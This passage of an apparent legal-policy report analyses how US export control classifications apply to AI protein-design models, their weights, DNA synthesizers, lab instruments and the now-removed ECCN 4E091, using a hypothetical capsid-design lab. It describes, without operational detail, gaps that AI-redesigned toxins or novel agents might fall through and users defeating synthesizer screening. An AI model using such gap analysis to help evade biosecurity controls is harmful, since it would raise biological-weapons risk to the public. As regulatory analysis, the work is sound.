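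BIS explained that member governments have comparable licence requirements and strict biosecurity standards. Consistent with this, it had approved about 1,000 applications to send these items to member countries in 2021 and denied none.

Ricin and saxitoxin, their genetic elements and the related technology stayed under CB Column 1 because of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They are the only items in these five entries still affected by Australia's single mark in the Country Chart. A U.S. laboratory therefore needs a CB licence to send ricin to Germany but not to send a culture of Ebola virus. The licence requirement is a poor guide to how hazardous an agent is, since a biosecurity assessor would hardly rank ricin as more dangerous than Ebola virus.

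The EAR describes the CB control on technology inconsistently, which affects design tools in particular. ECCN 1E001 covers both "development" and "production", and its licence table applies the CB control to technology for items in 1C351, 1C353 and 1C354 without separating the two. Section 742.2, which sets out the CB requirements, describes this technology as for "production and/or disposal". A design model mostly helps with development, so an exporter could argue that it needs no CB licence. Relying on that argument would be risky, because the ordinary procedure is to follow the licence table in the ECCN.

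### Is a digital sequence a genetic element?

A tube of DNA falls under 1C353 if it contains a gene specific to a listed virus. The status of the same sequence emailed as text is less obvious.

The better reading of ECCN 1C353 is that a text file is not a genetic element. The entry is in product group C (materials), and its examples are chromosomes, genomes, plasmids, transposons, vectors and inactivated organisms that contain recoverable nucleic acid. A technical note includes chemically synthesised genetic elements, which makes sense only for molecules. Section 742.2 also refers to synthesizer software that can build "functional genetic elements from digital sequence data", a phrase that distinguishes the genetic element from the data used to make it.

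Some of the entry's text could be read to cover sequence files, but the rest fits molecules much better. The list of examples is open-ended, and people often use "genome" to mean a file. Another technical note exempts most "nucleic acid sequences" of certain *E. coli* strains, which suggests that the entry could otherwise control sequences, though biologists also use "sequence" for the molecule.

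The file may still be technology under 1E001. A DNA supplier cannot make a particular gene without its sequence, so the sequence is information necessary for production. It is also a strong candidate for "required" technology. The chemistry of DNA synthesis is the same for any gene, like production methods A, B and C in BIS's 400 MHz example. The sequence makes this piece of DNA specific to a listed virus, so it corresponds to methods D and E.

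Most known sequences of listed agents are in public databases and so fall outside the EAR, but a sequence that a model has just designed is unpublished. If it codes for a listed toxin, a cautious laboratory would treat the file as 1E001 technology and check the recipient's country before sending it.

It is less clear how to classify an untested design. A model may wrongly predict that a sequence codes for a working variant of a listed toxin, and 1C353 has no rule for a sequence that only probably codes for one. BIS did not discuss such sequence files when it explained its 2023 and 2024 changes to these entries. A laboratory that needs certainty would have to ask BIS for a classification.

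### When is a model "required" technology?

For model weights, the laboratory asks four questions in order:

1. Do the weights concern a listed organism, gene or toxin?
2. Are they technology rather than software?
3. Are they for developing, producing or disposing of the listed item?
4. Is some portion of them peculiarly responsible for the characteristic that the entry describes?

The second question can decide the outcome by itself, because none of the five entries covers software. Section 742.2 imposes CB controls on some software for making chemical precursors, running toxic gas monitors and operating nucleic acid synthesizers (discussed in the next section), but not on software for designing or growing pathogens. Weights may therefore match 1E001 if they are technology, but they match nothing in this part of the list if they are software.

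A model built only to design conotoxins would be among the clearest candidates for a match. Conotoxins are small toxins from cone snails that chemists also study as painkillers. 1C351 lists them as a group, so a new member of the family probably counts. Design research is part of "development", and training on conotoxins would also give the weights a portion peculiar to those toxins.

Even here, someone could object that the weights do not contain the sequence of any new conotoxin. A user has to run the model to get one, and that sequence is the technology. On this view the model is like a toxicologist, who is not an item under the EAR even though the EAR can control the toxicologist's advice. The text of the EAR does not settle the point. The objection has some force, but the EAR's definition of technology includes formulae and models, which a user also has to work through to get an answer.

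The answer is clearer for a general protein model, because it is hard to find any portion of its weights that is peculiar to a toxin such as ricin. Its training data may include ricin, and a safety test may show that it can propose ricin variants, but the same weights also let it design an enzyme for washing powder. General capabilities such as "predicts immune escape" or "designs proteins that bind a target" therefore match nothing in these entries unless they involve a listed agent, however high the model scores. If a user applies the model to a listed agent, the laboratory classifies the output separately.

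Further training can bring a general model closer to the conotoxin case. If a laboratory trains it on unpublished data about a listed virus, the resulting changes to the weights may be the "required" portion. They would then remain controlled even if the laboratory also used them for work on less strictly controlled organisms. Developers sometimes keep such changes in a small separate file that modifies the original model, and that file is fairly easy to classify. If they merge the changes into the full weights, the "required" portion is hard to separate, so it is safest to treat the whole file as controlled.

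An unpublished method for destroying stocks of a listed bacterium can be controlled technology under ECCN 1E351. This entry is easy to overlook because a biosafety team would be pleased to see a model explain safe disposal, and a risk assessor would probably score the method as harmless or protective.

### Where the entries already use function

The two tests of harmfulness in 1C353 are the closest these entries come to the language of AI risk. The entry controls a gene specific to a listed bacterium or fungus if the gene or its product "represents a significant hazard to human, animal or plant health", or if the gene "could endow or enhance pathogenicity".

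The entry does not define "significant hazard", but it does define the pathogenicity test, which requires that inserting the sequence be likely to enable or increase an organism's ability to be used deliberately to cause disease or death. "Likely" is a higher bar than the "could" in the entry itself. The examples include changes to virulence, transmissibility, host range, stability, immune evasion, resistance to medical countermeasures and detectability. Biosecurity researchers would recognise nearly all of these from risk taxonomies.

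However, the tests only narrow the set of controlled genes. They apply only to genes specific to a listed bacterium or fungus, and they exclude the harmless ones, such as a gene for ordinary metabolism in the anthrax bacterium. They do not add genes from unlisted species, even genes that make an organism more transmissible.

The controls do cover some organisms that are not on the list. If a laboratory puts a virulence gene from the plague bacterium into a harmless laboratory strain, the modified strain falls under 1C353 even though its species is not listed in 1C351. In such a case, a result from the biosecurity team could bear directly on the ECCN, because a model's well-founded prediction that the gene will increase virulence is evidence that the gene meets the 1C353 test.

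The classification of avian influenza also depends partly on measured harm. ECCN 1C351 covers only highly pathogenic strains, defined by an index above 1.2 in one standard test on chickens or mortality of at least 75% in another. If an H5 or H7 virus meets neither threshold, a note calls for sequencing, and the entry covers the virus if one feature of its sequence resembles that of known highly pathogenic strains. A laboratory can therefore classify a virus partly from sequence data, but only once it knows that the virus is avian influenza.

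### How neosaxitoxin joined the list

Neosaxitoxin is a close relative of saxitoxin, the shellfish poison. In January 2023, a note in 1C351 still gave neosaxitoxin as an example of an EAR99 toxin. Later that year, the Australia Group agreed at its Paris plenary to control it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added it as 1C351.d.12, effective 23 December 2024, and deleted the note.

BIS added neosaxitoxin to the list because it is highly toxic, resists heat and causes symptoms similar to those of saxitoxin, which was already listed. But BIS listed it by name, not by these properties, so another toxin that shares them would need a separate decision.

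BIS can also remove items from the list in the same way. In January 2023, it added four marine toxins and removed cholera toxin, which had become common in biomedical research and is less poisonous to cells than toxins such as ricin.

Adding a pathogen or toxin to 1C351 also widens the ECCNs that refer to that entry. BIS pointed out in 2023 that 1E001 would cover technology for the four marine toxins without any change to its wording, and the same reasoning applies to neosaxitoxin. An unpublished method for producing neosaxitoxin that was EAR99 on 22 December 2024 could have become 1E001 technology the next day.

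The effect on genes is less certain. Many marine toxins are small molecules that organisms make using gene-encoded enzymes, so no single gene encodes the toxin itself. During the 2022 consultation, one respondent asked BIS whether the genes for such enzymes would be controlled along with the toxins. BIS answered that 1C353 was "sufficiently clear", which leaves open whether a gene for one enzyme in the process "codes for" the toxin. A developer whose model searches genomes for toxin-making genes would need to know whether 1C353 covers them.

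The insertion also renumbered the toxins after it. Ricin moved from paragraph .d.14 to .d.15 and saxitoxin from .d.15 to .d.16. Anyone who took ricin's paragraph number from a 2023 table and looked it up in the current text would find palytoxin, which does not need a CB licence for Australia Group members. A mapping table should therefore record the agent's name and the date of the text as well as the paragraph.

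### Agents that have no name

Sandbrink's objection to taxonomic lists extends to controls based on sequence similarity. He was concerned about wholly new agents, and also that an AI tool might give a known toxin a very different sequence while preserving its structure. He cautioned that it was unclear how often such redesigned toxins would still work. As a safeguard, he preferred mandatory screening of DNA orders with software that compares predicted protein structures as well as sequences.

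How well the argument fits the U.S. entries depends on how far a design departs from a listed agent.

| AI-designed item, once made | Result under 1C351 and 1C353 |
|---|---|
| Modified form of a listed virus | Covered, though no rule says when it stops being that virus |
| Rewritten gene that codes for the same listed toxin | Covered |
| Different protein with the same harmful effect as a listed toxin | Unclear; the entries set no measure of similarity |
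| Harmless organism with a harmful gene from a listed bacterium | Covered if the gene meets one of the two tests |
| Harmful organism built only from unlisted or newly invented genes | Not covered |

The entries cover modified versions of known agents better than the criticism suggests. They don't cover newly designed agents, which could do as much harm as anything on the list. Adding a name to the list can be slow even when scientists already know the toxin, as with neosaxitoxin. For a newly designed agent, the Australia Group would first have to learn that it exists. BIS can act sooner by giving an item a temporary code, but it too needs to know what to control.

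Defenders of the present system can reply that the EAR go beyond named items, because end-use controls also cover unlisted ones. Mondaq's *BIS Settlement Highlights Export Control Risks For Medical And Research Technology* describes a case involving a restricted recipient. Plexon, a Texas company, sold eight brain-recording systems worth about $180,000 to a Chinese military medical academy that BIS had placed on its list of restricted parties. In August 2026 Plexon agreed to a $1.7 million penalty, which BIS suspended on conditions. Plexon needed a licence because of who the customer was, and medical and research equipment was not exempt.

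The same approach could stop a novel agent from reaching a known weapons programme. It works less well when the recipient is on no list and the exporter has no reason to suspect a harmful use, which is probably the usual case for a new design that nobody has yet recognised as dangerous. The tests in 1C353 do not help either, since they apply only to genes from listed species. The approach therefore leaves out the agents that most concerned Sandbrink, so some researchers have proposed entries based on function.

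### The result for the capsid model

AAV is not listed in 1C351, and 1C354 does not cover it because it is an animal virus. Suppose the scientists have now checked the general protein data and found that all of it came from public databases and that a small fraction consists of proteins from several listed viruses and toxins. Their unpublished measurements concern only AAV. The table gives the result for each part on those facts.

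| Part | Match | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None found | The specialised training concerns AAV; the general part is not peculiar to any listed agent |
| Running code | None found | These entries do not cover software |
| Unpublished training data | None found | The measurements concern only AAV |
| Designed capsid sequences, as files | None found | They are not required for a listed agent or gene |
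| DNA made from those sequences | None found for the capsid gene | The laboratory must classify the therapeutic gene and any other viral genes separately |
| Production protocol | None found | It is for producing AAV |
| Safety evaluation report | Possibly 1E001 | It may contain unpublished information about listed pathogens |

These five entries therefore do not require a licence to send the weights to Germany or China, or to let the Chinese employee open them in Boston. But if the evaluation report contains 1E001 technology for a listed virus, the laboratory can send it to the German hospital without a CB licence but would need one before sending it to the Chinese institute or showing it to the employee.

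The result for the weights depends on the training data being limited to AAV. If the laboratory later adds unpublished measurements on chikungunya virus, which is listed in 1C351, the analysis of the weights starts again at the first of the four questions.

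## Laboratory equipment and its software: ECCNs 2B352, 2D352 and 2E001

The entries on pathogens and genes do not cover software or machines. Equipment for turning a designed sequence into DNA, growing cells and purifying the product is in Category 2 of the Commerce Control List, "Materials Processing". A biologist might not think to look there, since most of the category concerns machine tools and chemical processing equipment. Five of its entries are relevant to the laboratory.

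| ECCN | Product group | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2B352 | Equipment | Certain equipment for handling biological materials |
| 2D352 | Software | Certain software for DNA synthesizers |
| 2E001 | Technology | "Development" of most Category 2 equipment and software |
| 2E002 | Technology | "Production" of most Category 2 equipment |
| 2E301 | Technology | "Use" of 2B352 equipment and two groups of chemical equipment |

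### What ECCN 2E001 covers

In the eCFR text of 12 August 2026, the heading of 2E001 opens with "'Technology' according to the General Technology Note for the 'development' of equipment or 'software'". The rest limits this to items in three product groups of Category 2 and excludes fifteen ECCNs.

| Product group | ECCNs that 2E001 leaves out |
|---|---|
| 2A | 2A983, 2A984, 2A991, 2A994 |
| 2B | 2B991, 2B993, 2B996, 2B997, 2B998, 2B999 |
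| 2D | 2D983, 2D984, 2D991, 2D992, 2D994 |

Most of the rest is industrial equipment, including numerically controlled machine tools, spin-forming machines, valves and pumps for corrosive chemicals. The entry's only note is about fitting probes to measuring machines. The entry does not mention any pathogen, gene or AI capability.

ECCN 2E001 covers "technology" for the "development" of controlled items in Category 2, and a protein is not one of them. Technology for developing a listed pathogen or gene comes under 1E001 instead. The 2E001 heading is easy to misread as covering a model that helps scientists develop proteins, and at least one published policy tool assigns biological design capabilities to it.

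Although 2E001 is numbered as a national security entry, its national security control applies only to technology for certain items, chiefly machine tools. Technology for biological equipment or for 2D352 software falls under CB Column 2 and AT Column 1 of the licence table. As with most of the pathogen entries, exports to China therefore need a CB licence, but exports to Germany do not.

ECCNs 2E002 and 2E301 cover technology for the later stages of producing and using the same machine. If a company makes a DNA synthesizer that 2B352 controls, the company's unpublished design for the next version could fall under 2E001, its assembly and inspection procedures under 2E002, and its instructions for installing, running and repairing the machine under 2E301. Neither 2E002 nor 2E301 covers technology for 2D352 software, so a guide that explains only how to use that software falls under neither.

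The definition of "use" also joins its six activities, from operation to refurbishing, with "and". An exporter can therefore argue that a short operating guide, which covers only one of them, is not "use" technology. The exporter may not need that argument if the machine is being exported under a licence, because under the General Technology Note, licence exception TSU is available for the minimum information needed to install, operate, maintain or repair it. The exception does not cover development or production technology.

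### The equipment in ECCN 2B352

ECCN 2B352 covers only the items listed in its eleven paragraphs, although its heading refers broadly to equipment "capable of use in handling biological materials". A laboratory working with AI designs is most likely to encounter the following items.

| Paragraph | Equipment | Main parameters |
|---|---|---|
| .a | Complete high-containment facilities | P3 or P4 containment level |
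| .b | Fermenters for microorganisms, or for live cells that produce viruses or toxins | 20 litres or more; no release of aerosols |
| .c | Continuous centrifugal separators | More than 100 litres an hour; no release of aerosols; further conditions on construction |
| .d | Cross-flow filtration equipment | Filter area of 1 square metre or more; can be sterilised or disinfected in place, or uses disposable parts |
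| .j | DNA and RNA assemblers and synthesizers | Described below |
| .k | Peptide synthesizers | At least partly automated; can make 1 millimole or more |

These parameters do not depend on the organism. A 50-litre fermenter that meets paragraph .b is controlled whether a company uses it to grow a vaccine strain or AAV for gene therapy. Single-use bioreactors count as fermenters, and the same parameters apply to second-hand equipment. A separate rule makes some medical equipment EAR99 even if it contains listed components, but the rule does not apply if BIS controls those components for chemical and biological reasons, or if the equipment is for medical research.

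Paragraph .j is the one closest to the work of a biological design tool. It covers nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers that meet two conditions:

- They are partly or entirely automated.
- Their maker designed them to produce continuous strands longer than 1.5 kilobases (1,500 bases), with error rates below 5%, in a single run.

The gene for the largest AAV capsid protein is about 2,200 bases long, so a machine built to make the whole gene accurately in a single run would probably qualify. A machine that makes only short fragments, which a technician then joins by hand, would not meet the length condition even if the finished gene is long enough, because the machine must produce the required length "in a single run."

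The error rate is less clear, because the entry does not define it. If it means errors per base, a machine could make nearly 75 errors in a strand of 1,500 bases and still qualify, though a gene with that many errors would rarely work. If it means the share of finished strands with any error, the machine would have to make fewer than about one error in 29,000 bases, a limit more than a thousand times stricter. A manufacturer whose machine falls between the two limits should ask BIS for a classification. A buyer who plans to re-export the machine should ask the manufacturer which reading it used.

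### From a listed machine to technology

Information about AI or biology can fall under 2E001 only through a listed item. The laboratory can test it in three steps, assuming that the information is unpublished and otherwise subject to the EAR:

1. Identify the item that the information concerns, and confirm that it matches a Category 2 entry that 2E001 covers, such as 2B352 or 2D352.
2. Check that the information is necessary for developing that item.
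3. Check that the information is "required" for the characteristics that bring the item onto the list.

A protein-design model can produce something that passes all three. Suppose a company uses one to design an enzyme that adds bases to a growing DNA strand, and the enzyme lets a benchtop machine make accurate strands of 2,000 bases instead of 1,000. The machine would then meet paragraph .j. The unpublished enzyme sequence and its test results would be strong candidates for "required" technology, because they account for the machine exceeding 1,500 bases. The machine's touchscreen software would also be necessary, but any synthesizer could use it.

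The model that designed the enzyme is probably not itself "required" technology, for the same reason that general protein models rarely match 1E001. A model trained on one company's synthesis failures to find the settings that keep errors below the limit would be more likely to qualify.

Paragraph .b of 2B352 covers process control units designed for listed fermenters if they can monitor and control two or more conditions at once, such as temperature and acidity. An unpublished AI method for running such a unit could be 2E001 technology if it is what allows the unit to control several conditions together. If the unit could already do that and the method only improves yield, the method probably fails the third step. Finished control software sold by itself has no matching entry, because no Category 2 software entry covers fermenters.

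A model that designs toxins, by contrast, does not meet the first condition for 2E001, however much uplift it provides, because neither a toxin nor its gene is Category 2 equipment. Some of the clearest matches for 2E001 in AI-biology work are therefore engineering improvements that a biosecurity assessor might rate as low-risk, although better DNA synthesis can also make harmful designs easier to build.

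### The software entry and why BIS wrote it

ECCN 2D352 is the closest the list comes to naming a biological design tool. It covers software that meets both of these conditions, in the entry's own words:

- "designed for nucleic acid assemblers and synthesizers controlled by 2B352.j"
- "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data"

BIS added ECCN 2D352 on 5 October 2021. In the Federal Register (2021), it explained that the software could run controlled synthesizers to make pathogens and toxins "without the need to acquire controlled genetic elements and organisms". Export controls on virus samples do little to stop a recipient who can make the virus from a sequence file.

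The agency had first identified the software as a possible "emerging technology" under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and proposed a control in November 2020. The Australia Group, which then had 42 participating countries plus the European Union, considered the same control at a virtual meeting in May 2021. It adopted the control through its silence procedure, under which a measure passes if no member objects by a set date.

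One of the four respondents to the proposal objected that the phrase "capable of" gave too little weight to a product's normal purpose, so exporters might not realise that their software could do something beyond it. BIS replied that a control limited to software designed to make pathogens and toxins would have been "far too narrow". A developer therefore cannot avoid 2D352 by showing that its software is for medical research.

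The objection is weaker than it first seems, because the entry's other condition does concern purpose. The software must be designed for a controlled synthesizer, though it need not be designed for a harmful use of one. A general program that somebody later adapts to run a synthesizer would not obviously meet that condition.

Another respondent warned that benchtop machines could let unskilled people make dangerous DNA, and that users might tamper with the operating software to defeat built-in biosecurity screening. BIS thought this supported the control. But a program covered by 2D352 remains covered if it also screens orders for dangerous sequences. A program that only screens sequences would fall outside the entry because it neither designs nor builds anything.

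One respondent feared that the rule would damage research with allies. BIS replied that exports to Australia Group members would generally not need a licence. It expected the rule to generate only about 15 more licence applications.

The rule also widened 2E001 without changing its heading, much as newly listed toxins widen 1E001. Technology for developing 2D352 software came under 2E001 as soon as BIS created the 2D352 entry. BIS only had to add a reference to 2D352 in the licence table. A list of what 2E001 covers can therefore become outdated when BIS adds entries to groups 2A, 2B or 2D.

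### Three kinds of tool tested against 2D352

The table compares a synthesizer's control software, a model that only outputs sequences, and an AI agent that can plan experiments and send commands to laboratory machines.

| Condition | Synthesizer control software | Sequence-only design model | AI agent with an automated laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for a machine in 2B352.j | Yes | No | Depends on the machines and on which part of the system |
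| Capable of designing genetic elements | Arguable | Usually yes, if it outputs DNA | Yes, if it includes or can call a design tool |
| Capable of building them | Yes, through the machine | No | Yes, through a suitable machine |
| Likely result | Match | No match | Possible match for the connecting software or a complete package |

A user typically gives control software a finished sequence. The software divides the sequence into shorter pieces, works out the order of the reactions and instructs the machine to carry them out. Someone could object that the software only builds the sequence, because the user has already designed it.

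"Designing" could mean inventing a new gene, but that reading is hard to reconcile with the reasons for the rule. BIS was worried about software that operates synthesizers, much of which this reading would exclude from the entry. The words "from digital sequence data" also suggest a process that begins with a sequence. On this view, dividing the gene into pieces that the machine can make counts as designing. A driver that only opens valves on command has a better case for being outside 2D352, because it has no part in planning the DNA.

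If BIS has authorised the export of a synthesizer, the exporter may be able to send its object code (the machine-readable form of the program) without a separate licence. The General Software Note allows exception TSU for the minimum object code needed to install, operate, maintain or repair the machine. An upgrade that added new design features would go beyond that minimum.

A sequence-only model, which writes a new sequence to a text file, does not build a genetic element unless that term covers digital sequences as well as molecules. Under either reading, the model fails the design condition because its developer did not design it for a controlled synthesizer. This is true whether its weights are software or technology.

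The classification analysis changes if a manufacturer builds the model into the control software of a listed machine. The finished product could then take a request for a protein, design the gene and make that gene, which would match 2D352 much more clearly than ordinary control software does. If a model developer abroad receives unpublished details of how to build that product, those details could be 2E001 technology.

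The weights the developer supplies for such a product are harder to classify. They could be part of the 2D352 software, or technology for developing it. But weights that work equally well without a synthesizer do not seem peculiar to synthesizer software. The case for control is stronger if the developer has trained them further to avoid sequences that this particular machine fails to make.

For an AI agent, the laboratory has to find out which machines the agent can access. Many automated laboratories use liquid-handling robots and buy their DNA from a supplier. If none of the machines meets 2B352.j, the agent's software cannot match 2D352, even if the agent can design a virus and order its genes online.

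In Chan and colleagues' example, a language model wrote scripts for a liquid-handling robot, which then assembled DNA. This case is close to the boundary of paragraph .j, which covers "assemblers" as well as synthesizers, because a robot can join fragments into a strand longer than 1.5 kilobases. However, the paragraph covers only machines designed to do this, and a general liquid handler is designed to move liquids. A workstation sold specifically for assembling genes would be harder to exclude.

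If a listed machine is involved, whether the entry applies may depend on how the developer packages the system. The language model is a general-purpose product that is not designed for synthesizers. The program connecting it to the synthesizer is designed for that purpose, but it might only pass on commands. If the two are sold together as a system for designing and making DNA, they appear to meet both conditions. Shipping them in separate transactions may not avoid the entry, because the 2021 rule does not address AI agents or the treatment of components that arrive separately.

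ECCN 2B997 covers some robots that use sensor feedback to change their programs, and 2D991 covers software "specially designed" for using them. Both have only anti-terrorism controls, which affect few destinations, and 2E001 excludes both. A laboratory's robot and its software can therefore both be listed without either having a CB licence requirement.

An equivalent gap exists for peptides. Conotoxins are short enough for a peptide synthesizer to make without a gene, and 2B352.k covers the larger synthesizers. But 2D352 applies only to software for machines in 2B352.j. It therefore does not cover an AI system that designs peptides and makes them on a listed synthesizer, although exporting the synthesizer to China requires a licence and a new conotoxin would probably fall under 1C351.

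### Instruments that produce data for AI models

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has also controlled equipment because of the data it can produce for AI. Its interim final rule, *Controls on Certain Laboratory Equipment and Related Technology* (2025), took effect on 16 January 2025 and created ECCNs 3A069 and 3E069. These are in Category 3, Electronics, another category that a biologist is unlikely to check.

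ECCN 3A069 covers two kinds of instrument:

- flow cytometers and cell sorters that are "specially designed" for spectral analysis or have at least 26 detectors or channels
- liquid chromatography mass spectrometers that are "specially designed" for top-down proteomics, which analyses whole proteins without first cutting them into pieces

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Laboratory Instruments to Address Biotech Risks* explains that the cytometers measure many features of individual cells at once. The entry excludes certain medical devices that the Food and Drug Administration has authorised or exempted from premarket notification.

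BIS's rationale for the controls refers directly to biological AI. *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (Shenai, Hurewitz and colleagues, 2025), a law firm's summary, quotes BIS's view that the instruments are "highly suitable for generating large, detailed biological datasets", in which researchers can look for patterns governing how molecules, cells and organisms work. The summary describes the concern as the use of the instruments together with AI and biological design tools. BIS also cited evidence that certain countries were pursuing these technologies for military advantage. The agency's press release, *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), likewise linked responsible use of biotechnology to advances in AI and data science.

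Before the rule, these instruments were in ECCN 3A999, which had much lighter controls. According to Shenai and colleagues, they now need a licence for every destination outside Country Group A:1, a group of close U.S. allies. BIS presumes it will deny applications for several groups of countries, including the one that contains China, and considers the rest case by case. ECCN 3E069 covers technology for developing or producing the instruments, which is controlled for the same reasons.

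Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Address National Security Risks* (2025) reports that BIS accepted comments until 17 March 2025. Although the rule is interim, its entries are already in effect. Both were still on the list in the eCFR text of August 2026, so exporters have to comply with them.

These entries address a concern about AI by controlling equipment based on something an exporter can count, such as detectors. A cytometer is listed if it has at least 26 detectors or if its maker specially designed it for spectral analysis. Neither entry covers the data a cytometer produces. If a Boston hospital measures a million cells with a listed cytometer and sends the results to China to train a model, 3E069 does not cover the file, because that entry is limited to information for making cytometers. The hospital would still have to check the file against other entries and rules,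 including those on end use. The control may slow a foreign programme that needs to produce its own data, but it does not restrict datasets that a partner is willing to share.

### The result for the capsid model

The Boston laboratory buys its DNA from a supplier, and its model writes designs to a file without controlling any machine. Suppose the laboratory also grows AAV in a 50-litre bioreactor that meets paragraph .b of 2B352.

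| Part | Match in the equipment entries | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | None found | Not designed for a synthesizer and not required for developing Category 2 equipment or software |
| Running code | None found | It outputs sequences and cannot build DNA |
| Unpublished training data | None found | It concerns AAV capsids, not the design or manufacture of instruments |
| Designed sequences | None found | They specify what a synthesizer should make, not how to make a synthesizer |
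| Production protocol | Possibly 2E301 | It may include unpublished instructions for using the bioreactor |
| Remote support | Possibly 2E301 | A scientist may explain how to install, run and repair the bioreactor |

The protocol combines two kinds of information. The cell density, temperature and harvest time that suit AAV concern growing the virus, not how a 20-litre or larger vessel operates without releasing aerosols, so they are unlikely to be "required" technology for the bioreactor. Unpublished procedures for installing the bioreactor's seals, checking its containment and overhauling it are much closer to 2E301. The laboratory could put those procedures in a separate document that it does not send to China.

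If the Chinese institute asks for the same kind of bioreactor, shipping it requires a CB licence even though AAV is unlisted and the purpose is medical. The German hospital could receive the bioreactor and the procedures without a CB licence.

The answer for the code would change if the laboratory bought a synthesizer that meets paragraph .j and wrote a program to plan and make each new capsid gene automatically. That program would probably fall under 2D352, and sending it to China would need a licence. Showing its source code to the Chinese employee in Boston would also need a licence, as a deemed export, but letting the employee run a compiled copy without seeing the source code or any controlled technology would not. The laboratory should keep the program separate from the model, with its own record, so that the synthesizer software does not complicate the classification of everything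 shipped with it.

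## Model weights: ECCN 4E091 and its removal in November 2026

BIS removed ECCN 4E091 from the Commerce Control List on 19 November 2026. A laboratory that sends model weights abroad after that date does not have to check them against the entry, however large the model. The entry still matters to people classifying exports because older copies of the regulations contain it. It also shows how BIS turned a concern about AI, including its use in biological weapons, into a number that an exporter could calculate.

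### What the entry covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created ECCN 4E091 in Category 4 (computers) through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. *The Parting Blow*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, quotes the entry as covering the "parameters" of an AI model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more "operations". Parameters meant any values a model learns in training, including its weights and any other learned values stored with them. In places BIS wrote "more than" 10<sup>26</sup>, which would change the result only for a model trained with exactly that many operations.

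Although BIS classed the weights as technology, the rule described AI models as a whole as "software programs".

The count covered all training, including fine-tuning, but not data collection or curation. Suppose a company trained a closed model with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and later fine-tuned it with another 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The total would have been 1.05 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so the fine-tuned weights would have matched 4E091, though the original weights did not.

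The result would have been different if the company had first published the original weights. A note to the entry excluded published weights, using the same test of publication as section 734.7. It also excluded privately fine-tuned versions of published weights if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25% of a reference figure, whichever was higher. The company's extra 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would have been within that limit.

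BIS excluded open models from the control because it knew of none trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and judged that the benefits of open release outweighed the risks for the time being. For instance, small research groups could use open weights to study safety and build defences.

A second note set the reference figure and let the threshold rise. BIS did not want to control closed models that were weaker than something anyone could download, so the note excluded any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model on "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks". If matching that model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> would have been outside the entry. Exporters could determine for themselves whether a model was excluded, using BIS's guidance or a technical opinion from the U.S.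 AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or they could ask BIS for a classification. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) also predicted that BIS would raise the 10<sup>26</sup> figure itself over time.

Under the second note, a strong open chatbot could have released a closed protein model from control even if the chatbot could not design a protein, because the most advanced open model on general benchmarks is likely to be a chatbot.

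### Licences, staff access and foreign models

ECCN 4E091 required a licence for every destination. BIS imposed this requirement for regional stability and added an anti-terrorism control for a few countries. Biological weapons were part of BIS's case for the entry, but it did not use the chemical and biological (CB) reason for control, so a search of the Commerce Control List for CB controls would have missed 4E091.

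The licence policy depended on where the recipient was located and where it or its ultimate parent had its headquarters.

| Recipient | Licence exception | Policy on applications |
|---|---|---|
| Based in one of 18 listed allies, such as Germany | Available, with security conditions | Presumption of approval |
| Based in most other countries | Generally unavailable | Presumption of denial |
| Based in China, Macau or another country in Country Group D:5 | Unavailable | Presumption of denial |

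An overseas branch of a company from the United States or a listed ally could also use the exception, but not in Macau or the D:5 countries. One passage of BIS's explanation refers to a presumption of denial for "every" application, but the detailed provisions and Gibson Dunn's summary both give the more lenient policy for allies. BIS justified its stricter policy for other countries by pointing out that weights are easy to copy and that a terrorist organisation that obtained them once could keep the model's full capabilities permanently.

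The rules on staff access were much less strict. The licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to people employed by organisations with headquarters in the United States or a listed ally. The Chinese employee in Boston could have opened 4E091 weights without a licence under this entry, but would need one to see 1E001 technology for a listed virus. The rule also added no restriction on using a model through an application or programming interface, because BIS wanted foreign customers to benefit from advanced models without holding the weights.

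The rule also covered models trained abroad. A foreign direct product rule makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if it was made with certain U.S. technology or equipment. The new one, in section 734.9(l), applied to 4E091 weights produced outside the United States using advanced chips or servers that were subject to the EAR. If a French company had trained a closed model in Paris on such chips, the model would have been covered, even if the company later fine-tuned it on other hardware. Gibson Dunn expected few closed frontier models to fall outside the rule, but doubted that every foreign developer would know about the U.S. claim of jurisdiction or accept it. Weights subject to the EAR did not always need a licence, since the exceptions for allies still applied.

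### What BIS said about biological weapons

BIS's main biological example was a model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. BIS warned that such a model "could lower barriers to the development of chemical or biological weapons" by giving non-experts protocols and troubleshooting help. It cited a 2024 threat assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and a 2024 Department of Homeland Security report on AI and weapons of mass destruction.

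The example combines a biological design tool's training data with the kind of help users get from a language model. The Boston laboratory's model can propose a capsid but cannot explain why a cell culture died.

BIS chose to control weights partly because someone who has them can more easily remove a developer's safeguards, such as a chatbot's refusal to help with a weapon. This reason is stronger for language models than for biological design tools, few of which have safeguards to remove.

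BIS chose the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations as much for what it could control as for danger. It acknowledged that smaller models had already shown "concerning capabilities". It left them out because copies of their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so a licence requirement would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with about 10<sup>26</sup> operations, to lower the barriers to dangerous activities significantly. The threshold is therefore not evidence that models below it were safe.

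### Working out the number of operations

A developer can estimate the computation used to train most language and sequence models from two numbers:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each parameter, the model performs roughly two operations to process one token (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training the capsid model therefore takes about 6 × 10 billion × 1 trillion, or 6 × 10<sup>22</sup>, operations. This is about 1/1,700 of the 4E091 threshold, so the laboratory does not need a more precise figure.

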